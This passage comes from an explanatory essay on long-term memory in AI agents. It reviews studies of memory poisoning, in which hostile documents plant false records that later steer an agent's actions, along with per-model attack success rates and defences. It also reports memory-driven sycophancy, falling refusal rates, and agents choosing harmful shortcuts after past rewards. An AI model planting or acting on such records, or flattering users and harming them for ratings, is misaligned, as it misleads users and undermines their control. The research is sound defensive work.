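A reasonable requirement is that someone other than the editor can find out about the edit. For the deleted address, Mara could receive a confirmation, and the operator could log the date and reason without the address itself. Before changing the meaning of one of her preferences, the operator should ask her, because nobody else knows what she meant. The developer who changed "short trips" to "trips under 500 km" had a log but could not tell whether the correction was right.

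### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an outsider causes an agent to store a false or harmful record. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes overwriting correct memories, making misleading ones more prominent, and making corrupted ones appear to come from a trusted source. Making a false record more prominent affects retrieval much as changing a ranking rule does, but with hostile intent.

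Researchers make different assumptions about how much access the outsider has. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) considers an outsider who can write to the store directly, perhaps through a compromised plug-in, a store shared by several users, or an insider's account. In most recent tests, the outsider controls only a document, email or web page that the agent reads during ordinary work, and has no part in later conversations.

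A poisoned memory can affect an agent weeks after it read the hostile text, when the source document is no longer in the context. This makes the cause much harder for the user to find than in ordinary prompt injection, where the text affects the agent while it is reading the document.

A stored claim isn't necessarily harmful. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent later relies on the memory as a preference, decision or permission that no entitled person expressed. If Mara's assistant records that a hotel's website calls the hotel her favourite, the record is accurate. The harm begins when the assistant treats the claim as Mara's own and books the hotel because of it.

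### Writing, retrieval and use

Poisoning affects a decision only if the agent stores the false record, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Published success rates may refer to any of these stages. The abbreviation RSR, for instance, means the rate of retrieval in one benchmark and the rate of later use in another.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three stages separately. The researchers paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's conversation and 200 its actions with tools. For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 of the false memories directly in the store, so that even a model that rarely stored them would be tested on enough of them. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory.

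The table shows the results for actions with tools when the model managed its own memory and the later request was related. A separate model selected the memories in the retrieval stage.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
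| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show why the stages need separate figures. The model rarely stored the false memory, but followed it in most cases once it was in the store. Its resistance at the writing stage would therefore give little protection against someone with direct access to the store. It was also much worse at rejecting false memories about conversation, storing 64.2% of them.

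Multiplying the three rates gives only a rough estimate of the rate for the whole attack. The product is about 4% for Sonnet and 79% for GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for these actions, so the product is too high for GPT-5.4, perhaps because the memories that are easiest to plant aren't the ones a model acts on most readily.

Poisoning was much less effective when the later request had nothing to do with the false memory. Agents retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and when they did, they used it only 6% to 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 also stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software.

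### Two agents built on the same model

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes is open source and can also turn completed tasks into skills. The paper's benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 poisoning cases of six kinds, involving files, email, calendars and other everyday tools. After each task, a judging model checked the agent's memory for the false record. The researchers then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the record had influenced the response.

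| Agent | Stored the false record | Influenced later, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of poisoning and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the scaffold. Hermes saves information more freely and inserts its memory into the instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, in the tests, retrieved memories only when the agent called a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that features that help an agent remember more also make it easier to poison.

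The difference was largest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts and contained no instruction to save anything. Hermes stored 64.50% of these and OpenClaw 8.33%. The study tested only one model and two agents, so it can't show how common such large differences are. It also delivered some of the material as labelled blocks of text instead of through the tools an agent would normally use.

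### One false record over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happens after a false record enters the memory store. The benchmark has 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and team messaging. The false content usually appears once, in the first session, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks while its memory system stores, links and rewrites records as usual.

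The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. Graphiti is the graph software behind Zep, and Memora stores facts with links to the episodes they came from. For the last column, another model adapted the false content to each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, adapted content |
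|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

Graphiti stored the false content almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking example, an episode contained the content word for word, but the facts the search returned didn't include it. Someone inspecting such a store would think it was badly compromised, although the agent was behaving normally. Conversely, a single false record that the agent retrieves for every task could do more harm than many it never retrieves.

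The false content also spread to other records. When an agent acted on it, the memory system stored an account of that action, which could repeat the false content. With adapted content in A-MEM, 13.29% of the later retrievals contained only these newer copies, and another 49.55% contained both copies and originals. A rollback that deleted only the original record would therefore leave copies that the agent could still retrieve.

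The effect was weaker when the store was already well filled. Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, then mixed all four kinds of work. At most 5.32% of tasks were affected, and with Letta none were. But small rates add up over many tasks, and with Memora, 45.16% of the sequences still had at least one affected task.

### Defences and what they cost

A defence can intervene when the agent stores a record, retrieves one or is about to act. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several instructions telling the model not to form memories from outside content. An automatic search for better wording produced the best version. The table shows how often models stored false memories about conversations, including when the attacker could adapt to the new instructions.

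| Model | No defence | Improved instructions | Improved instructions, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

(The study's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek's last figure.) The figures for Kimi show that even excellent results against an unchanged attack guarantee little, so a defence needs to be tested against attackers who know about it.

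The instructions seemed to do little harm, since models still saved information reliably when users directly asked them to. But explicit requests are the easiest case. An assistant also needs to remember useful details from documents, such as the check-in time in Mara's hotel confirmation, and a strict rule against storing outside content could prevent that.

Dash and colleagues measured another cost, false alarms. They tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on poisoned and harmless inputs.

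| Detector | Harmless inputs flagged | Poisoned inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1.0% | 67.7% |
| CommandSans | 45.0% | 52.3% |
| PIGuard | 0.3% | 38.3% |
| DataFilter | 53.3% | 23.0% |

PromptArmor was clearly the best, but even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If an assistant read 100,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the poisoned documents and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. It also caught only 42.50% of the poisoned inputs that resembled ordinary information, compared with 84.44% of those with recognisable instructions. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning gave mixed results. CommandSans improved to a detection rate of 61.00% and a false-alarm rate of 8.67%, while PromptArmor became slightly worse on both measures.

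Torres and colleagues combined a policy on what the agent may save with an optional screen that checks each record on retrieval. Without this defence, about 98% of their attacks reached the store, and about 60% later influenced the agent. They report that the defence greatly reduced the attacks' success with little loss of recall or task performance. Checking at retrieval can catch records already in the store, but the agent has to repeat the check whenever it uses its memory.

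Limiting what an agent can do with a memory may be more practical than deciding whether the memory is true. *SAFE-Mem* proposes blocking only the uses of a memory that its source can't support. Mara's assistant could then use a hotel's website as evidence of the hotel's check-in time, but not as evidence that Mara prefers the hotel or has agreed to pay. The assistant would lose little useful information, and the rule would apply even to false statements that look ordinary. The rule works only if the scaffold records where each input came from and that record survives when a model later rewrites the memory.

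## How stored memories change what an agent does

Even an accurate record that came from Mara herself can lead to a bad booking, because its effect depends on how the assistant uses it. Ding and colleagues distinguish five roles for a stored item: evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill to repeat, and a standing commitment, which the agent carries out without deciding again.

### Five uses of one sentence

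Suppose Mara asks in October for a weekend in Bergen. The train from Oslo takes almost seven hours and the flight takes about one. The store still contains "Mara would rather not fly on short trips".

| Role | How the assistant treats the sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | As something Mara said in March about a two-hour train journey | Asks whether she would fly this time |
| Preference | As a reason to rank trains above flights | Proposes the train and lists the flight as an alternative |
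| Policy | As a ban on flights for short trips | Shows only trains, and gives up if they are full |
| Skill | As part of a routine that worked for Paris | Repeats the steps from March and picks a train after work on Friday, which arrives in the middle of the night |
| Standing commitment | As an order to buy train tickets | Buys the ticket as soon as she gives the dates |

The second row is closest to what Mara said, because "would rather" allows exceptions. Asking her would be safer for a journey this long, but an assistant that treated every record only as evidence would constantly ask questions. Buying the ticket immediately would break the rule in the assistant's self-description to ask her before paying.

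The sentence is identical in all five rows, so if the store has no field for the intended role, the model has to infer it. The role can also change without anyone editing the sentence, and comparing versions of the record would not reveal the change. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the default values for a tool. If the scaffold fills in "train" whenever the assistant searches for transport, the search returns no flights, and the preference works as a policy. They also warn that an agent may treat a skill learned from one success as a commitment and repeat it in a situation it no longer fits.

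### Copying past episodes

An agent with memory usually receives more text than one without, so a difference in their behavior may come from length alone. A better test keeps the amount of text roughly constant and changes the content.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicts the path of a self-driving car, and the third identifies attacks on networked devices. Before each task, the scaffold retrieves a fixed number of similar past tasks and what the agent did in them.

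The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as well. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because a model may give similar answers to similar tasks even without memory. Their comparison of rules for saving tasks is more informative:

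| What the agent added to its starting examples | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every completed task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that an automatic evaluator approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Each agent retrieved the same number of examples under every rule, so a longer context probably does not explain these differences. For the driving agent, the researchers also kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better with the corrected outputs, and the gap widened over time when it saved everything or relied on the automatic evaluator. The errors in the records therefore caused the harm. The agent retrieves a bad path, produces a similar one and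 saves that too.

Similarly, if Mara's assistant once didn't check the return train but saved the booking as a success, it may well skip the check next time.

Most deployed agents can't use the strictest rule because it requires already knowing the correct answer. Removing bad memory records later also requires good judgement. When Xiong and colleagues deleted memory records that had repeatedly led to poor results, accuracy on health records rose from 38.89% to 42.65% with the strict check. With the automatic evaluator, the same policy lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.67% to 53.08%.

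*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) examines errors in three newer models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The work is by a different team from the one that ran the prefill experiments. It describes a cycle termed error reproduction, in which an agent acts on a wrong lesson and then learns it again from the records of those actions. Deleting the original may therefore not be enough, as with a planted record. The paper reports associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove that one caused the other.

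Their results also qualify the case against saving everything. In tests of simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments, agents that retrieved past attempts did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and test. Xiong and colleagues had compared saving everything with keeping a small set of reliable examples, which is a stronger baseline than no memory. An agent with no examples can benefit from a mix of its own correct and incorrect attempts, even if a few correct ones would help more.

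### Agreeing with a remembered user

Sycophancy in a language model is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it has information about the user. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

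The models gave advice with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
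| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

To test the effect of length, Jain and colleagues replaced each student's conversations with unrelated ones of the same total length. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of the students' own conversations may therefore come from a long context of any kind. Llama's figures are the least certain because it produced nonsense with many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

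The profiles condense the same conversations, so length can't explain their larger effect. But the researchers supplied each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. In the two models they checked, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, a more accurate picture of a student's personality wasn't associated with a significantly larger increase in sycophancy. A useful further control would be to give the model the same instruction with another student's profile. If sycophancy rose just as much, the remembered facts wouldn't be the cause.

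A model's knowledge of the user mattered more when it explained political issues. Students rated how closely explanations from the same two models reflected their own views. Adding the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's views very accurately, the rating was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it couldn't infer them at all. The effect is modest, and some users may want explanations that start from their own outlook.

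Memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable, and GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, is the clearest exception. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) describes two later studies on related questions. MemSyco-Bench tests whether an agent follows verified evidence when it conflicts with a memory about the user. De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models were better at resisting open pressure to change an answer, although a stored profile doesn't apply that kind of pressure.

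### Becoming less cautious after success

Agents that learn from experience often save the methods that worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes agents less likely to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of fixing software bugs and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers given with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

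This comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effects of a longer prompt or a change of setting. The strategies made the prompt longer, and they may also have made the harmful request look like routine programming. An equally long text on another subject would help control for length, and coding advice that didn't come from the agent's own work would help control for setting. Changes other than memory can also reduce refusals. When Shao and colleagues let an agent on Qwen2.5-72B optimise the steps of its workflow instead, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

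A second experiment used handwritten histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. It covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the company. GPT-5 did so least often. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the seven models made such choices.

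Because the researchers wrote the histories, these rates don't measure how often agents would learn bad shortcuts in ordinary use. The rates differ strikingly from those of agents with no memory, but a better comparison would be agents given a history of the same length in which the shortcut sometimes failed.

The best evidence that particular memories matter, and not just their quantity, comes from a simulation in which an agent built up its own history. The agent, again on Qwen2.5-72B, handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. A slowly growing context wouldn't easily explain such a sudden change. But this was one simulation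 with only ten test requests at each point.

Telling the model to treat memories as references and make its own decision helped only partly. It raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the average rate of harmful choices in the handwritten cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. All these results come from models released by 2025, and the large fall in refusals as memories accumulated comes from only one of them.

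A travel assistant faces a milder version of the same risk. If Mara praises it for a quick booking that it made without asking, it may learn to stop asking.

### Acting on outdated records

People often reveal that something has changed without mentioning the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. To test each system, the researchers asked whether the user still cycles, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning cycling or the injury.

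The first three result columns below cover the easier half of the scenarios, where both remarks are about the same thing, such as the user's home. The last column covers all scenarios.

| System | Recognised the change when asked | Rejected the outdated assumption | Used the new fact unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
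| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 17.8% |

An agent may recognise that a fact is outdated and still fail to act on the new one. If Mara asked for "the usual train from Lyon" after moving from Lyon to Oslo, an assistant might book it even though it would correctly answer "Oslo" when asked where she lives.

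This failure can occur without a memory system, because the first four models received the conversations directly in their context windows. Adding a memory system doesn't reliably prevent it. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, LightMem improved on the plain model, but Zep, A-MEM, Mem0 and LiCoMemory scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. For the unprompted requests, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, but the answers were still wrong in 78.6% of those. The histories were up to 150,000 tokens long, which may make the task harder. Repeating the test with only the two relevant conversations would show how much the length matters.

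Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, and a good assistant might ask whether they have moved.

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides which old records each new message invalidates. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score to 68.0%, mostly because the model got better at recognizing changes and resisting outdated assumptions. The model still used the new fact unprompted in fewer than half the scenarios.

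Hu and Ramachandran tested more directly whether the label "memory" matters. They gave models the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message, alongside the correct value from an authoritative source. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the wrong item 31% of the time when it was presented as a memory, 62% when it was a document and 22% when it was an earlier message. The 8-billion-parameter model followed it at most 3% of the time in any form. The problem therefore extends to outdated text in general.

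The larger model was much more vulnerable to misleading dates. It never followed a plain outdated note, but it followed the note in 94% to 100% of cases when the researchers made it look most current. Trusting the newest date is often sensible, so the dates have to be right. If a background process rewrites "Mara lives in Lyon" in June and stamps it with the date of the rewrite, her old address will look newer than her message from Oslo in May.

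When Hu and Ramachandran added the source and date to each item, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on conflicting information rose from 41% to 95%. Removing the outdated item raised it to 100%. For the smallest model, the same steps raised accuracy from 49% to 79% and then to 95%. These models are all small by current standards, so larger ones may resolve such conflicts better.

Outdated records harm some systems more than others. In one domain tested in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), they caused statistically significant harm in only one of the memory designs, a hybrid.

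### What correct memories add

Stored memory helps most clearly when a task depends on a fact that only the store contains. In a separate set of tasks, Hu and Ramachandran asked Qwen3 models to choose things such as a user's usual airline from three options. Accuracy was 35% to 37% without memory, close to guessing, and 94% to 100% with a correct record. With an outdated record, it was close to zero. The two records differed only in the value they gave, so that value must have caused the difference in accuracy. The models had no way to tell that the outdated record was wrong, so the memory system has to keep records current.

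Past episodes can also help an agent complete tasks. The table shows success rates on tasks the agents hadn't practised, averaged across Wang and colleagues' three tests.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Past attempts | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Lessons drawn from past attempts | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
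| Past attempts with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

In the last row, the agent either uses relevant past attempts as they are or turns them into advice for the current task and then discards the advice. It chooses based on what worked for similar tasks. This design had the highest average for every model, but its lead over storing both attempts and lessons was under one point for Gemma.

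The study did not test equally long irrelevant text, but Llama's results make it unlikely that extra text alone produces the gains. Past attempts and lessons each helped Llama, but using both was barely better than using no memory. A memory design that helps one model can also harm another. With ExpeL, an older system that learns rules from experience, Qwen's success rate in simulated housework rose from 70.4% to 88.0%, while Llama's fell from 29.3% to 7.2%.

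An agent can also ignore a correct memory. For example, Mara's assistant could retrieve "Mara lives in Oslo" and still book a train from Lyon. On the hard tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved text contained the latest correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Even with a full transcript, the agent ignored up to half of the relevant facts in tasks that required several.

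## What it means for an agent to stay the same agent

An agent's memories can change what it does even if its model and instructions stay the same. If someone rewrites those memories, whether it is still the same agent depends on what "the same" means. The agent's user, its developer and a court deciding who should pay for a wrong booking may each mean something different by it.

### Four senses of identity

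People who call an agent "the same" may mean any of these:

- **The same base model.** The weights are identical. An operator can check this easily, but it doesn't distinguish Mara's assistant from others that run on the same model.
- **The same self-description.** The wording has not changed. Many assistants may share this text too.
- **The same remembered history.** The store contains records of the same past events.
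- **The same pattern of conduct.** The agent makes similar choices in similar situations, such as asking Mara before it pays.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates two questions that apply to the items on this list. The persistence question is whether someone who existed earlier still exists. The characterization question is which properties make someone the person she is. If a woman's character changes dramatically, her friends may say she has become a different person, but that remark assumes she still exists. Mara probably means something similar if she complains after an update that she has "a different assistant". Self-description and conduct are mainly relevant to characterization, while the model and the history are more natural candidates for what persists.

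### Locke's memory criterion and its critics

The best-known memory-based account of persistence is the memory criterion, under which a person $x$ at one time is the same as a person $y$ at another time if and only if $x$ can remember an experience of $y$'s, or the reverse. It goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, though scholars dispute whether he held it in this form. To apply it to an agent, we can read "experience" as an event the agent took part in and "remember" as having a record of that event. This reading doesn't assume that the agent is conscious.

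Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, objected with a story that *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (2010) reprints. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and becomes a general in old age. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The argument then runs as follows:

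1. The officer remembers the boy's experience, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers the officer's experience, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the boy.
4. The general remembers nothing that the boy experienced, so by the memory criterion he is not the boy.

Routine maintenance can put an agent in the general's position. Suppose Mara's assistant retrieves the March episode in May, and the May episode in early November, after the operator has deleted every record more than six months old. Under the criterion, the November assistant is the same agent as the May assistant, and the May assistant is the same agent as the March assistant, but the November assistant is not the same agent as the March assistant.

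The criterion's phrase "can remember" is also less clear for an agent. If it means that some query would find the record, the assistant can still remember March after the developer's change to the recency weight. If it means that the record would come up in ordinary use, the assistant may no longer be able to remember March.

Derek Parfit's account avoids Reid's contradiction. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes his psychological connectedness as direct causal links, such as a memory, a lasting belief or an intention that someone later carries out, and psychological continuity as overlapping chains of those links. The general is continuous with the boy because the officer connects them, and the November assistant is continuous with the March assistant because the May assistant connects them. The links don't have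 to be memories of events. If the assistant learned a booking routine in March and still uses it, the routine connects it to March even after the memory of learning it is gone.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, had raised a different objection in 1736: the memory criterion is circular. People can seem to remember things that happened only to others, so the criterion has to count only genuine memories. But a memory of an experience is genuine only if the person remembering it is the person who had it. The criterion therefore relies on the identity it is supposed to explain.

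Sydney Shoemaker answered by replacing memory with quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right way. She doesn't have to be the person who had the experience. Parfit adopted the idea and, according to *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity*, a set of notes on the dispute, treated intentions in the same way.

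For people, quasi-memories of someone else's life are a thought experiment. For agents, they are easy to create. Suppose the store contains the sentence "I booked the Hotel Norge for 3 October". It could have any of these origins:

| Origin of the record | Did the booking happen? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| This assistant made the booking and saved the episode | Yes | Memory |
| Another assistant made the booking, and a developer copied its records into this store | Yes | Quasi-memory only |
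| A web page caused the assistant to save a false record | No | Neither |

The model receives the same sentence in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires provenance, the record of where the sentence came from. "In the right way" also needs a definition for agents. If a model has rewritten the episode twenty times, the booking is still a cause of the sentence, but it may no longer determine the sentence's content.

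Reid's own view of identity suits agents better than his objection alone suggests. *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (Speaks, 2006) attributes to Reid the claim that memory is evidence of identity but does not constitute it. The general's memory of the battle is a reason to believe he was there, but it doesn't make him the same man who was there. An agent's memory store is weaker evidence than human memory in one respect, because anyone with access can write a convincing record. A protected log showing which process sent the booking would be better evidence.

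### Copying, merging and replacing a store

Copying a memory store also creates a problem for the view that psychological continuity makes an agent the same agent over time. If an operator copies everything and runs two assistants, each is continuous with the original. But they can't both be identical with it, because they would then be identical with each other, and there are two of them.

Some philosophers add a non-branching condition, under which continuity amounts to identity only if there is exactly one successor. For software, this has the odd consequence that whether Mara's assistant survived the night would depend on whether someone had started a copy in another data centre. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Concern for the future and responsibility for the past could then depend on continuity and extend to two successors.

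*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that whoever makes a copy must decide what to include: the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. It also raises the question of which copy counts as the original. Operators sometimes need a practical answer quickly. If Mara had told her assistant to buy a ticket on Friday, both copies would inherit the instruction, and each might buy one. A theory of identity wouldn't prevent the double purchase, so the operator has to assign the task to one copy.

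The reverse problem arises if the two assistants run separately for a month and the operator then merges their memory stores. The merged assistant has records of being in two conversations at once, and the memory criterion counts it as the same agent as each of the originals, even though they were two separate assistants. Consolidation could also blend an episode from each into a summary of something neither did.

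An agent's memory store can also be replaced. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone erases Charlie's memories and replaces them with accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Those who base identity on psychological continuity have reason to say that Fawkes has returned, while those who base it on the body can say that this is Charlie with new memories. An agent has no body to support the second answer, and the nearest equivalent, its hardware, may change between messages.

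### Four changes to Mara's assistant

The table applies the four senses to four possible changes. The store here includes the self-description, so the new model in the top row receives it too.

| Change | Same base model? | Same self-description? | Same remembered history? | Same conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator moves the store to a new model | No | Yes | Yes, as text | Uncertain, because the new model may respond differently to the same records |
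| The operator gives the store to two running copies | Yes, for both | Yes, for both | Yes up to the copying, then each adds its own | Similar at first, but may diverge |
| Someone rewrites the history and leaves the self-description alone | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not where the altered records matter |
| The operator wipes the store and keeps only the self-description | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps in general manner, but not in choices that relied on the lost records |

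If two copies of an agent read and write one shared store, their histories don't diverge, but each copy will retrieve records of things the other did. Each record then needs a label showing which copy acted.

Checking the model and the self-description would reveal no problem in the bottom two rows. Both assistants would introduce themselves to Mara as before, but only the wiped one would have reason to ask where she lives.

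Rewriting also comes in degrees. If someone alters one record out of 200, the assistant keeps nearly all its links to the past. Parfit's connectedness allows for this, since there can be more or fewer links, but Reid denied that personal identity has degrees. Parfit's notion is more useful to an operator, though counting altered records is a poor way to measure the change, because one record about payment could matter more than fifty about hotel breakfasts.

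### What is the individual?

The four senses leave open what kind of thing has the history. Philosophers have recently proposed several answers, mostly with single conversations in mind.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He credits it with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that describe its behaviour without settling whether it has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his case against the view that users talk to the model itself or to a particular machine. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A provider may process successive messages in different data centres, and one chip may handle many conversations at the same time. *Are LLMs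 persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from page to page although machines around the world implement it.

On Chalmers's view, the individual survives even if a different model takes over halfway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because a language model temporarily stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before it wrote the line's first word.

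If a different model takes over the conversation, it can't use the first model's intermediate results. It receives only the words written so far and computes its own results, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore conclude that such a conversation involves successive minds. If the same model continues on another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same results, and they think a single individual may persist.

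This argument has an awkward consequence for agents with long-term memory. Mara's sessions in March, May and September were separate conversations, and the memory store carried a few sentences between them but none of the intermediate results. If the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation, Mara dealt with three individuals. Chalmers's thread might extend across the sessions if retrieved records count as continuing the earlier context, but they preserve much less of it than a full transcript does.

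Jonathan Birch argues that no individual persists even within a single conversation. A data center in Vancouver may process one message and another in Virginia the next, and he holds that the text linking them is too little for psychological continuity. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's intermediate results provide far more continuity than the text does. Their reply doesn't apply across sessions, because only the text remains.

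Keeling and Street answer Birch differently. They place the character in the interaction between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines or models take part. On their test, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them allows efficient, accurate predictions that lower-level descriptions can't match. Some characters fail this test. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, attributing minds to the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard helps to predict the game, but attributing minds only to the two players gives a simpler and more robust explanation. Keeling and Street think conversations with language models have no such simpler explanation. They argue only that their view is plausible, and their argument depends on a theory of mind that many philosophers reject.

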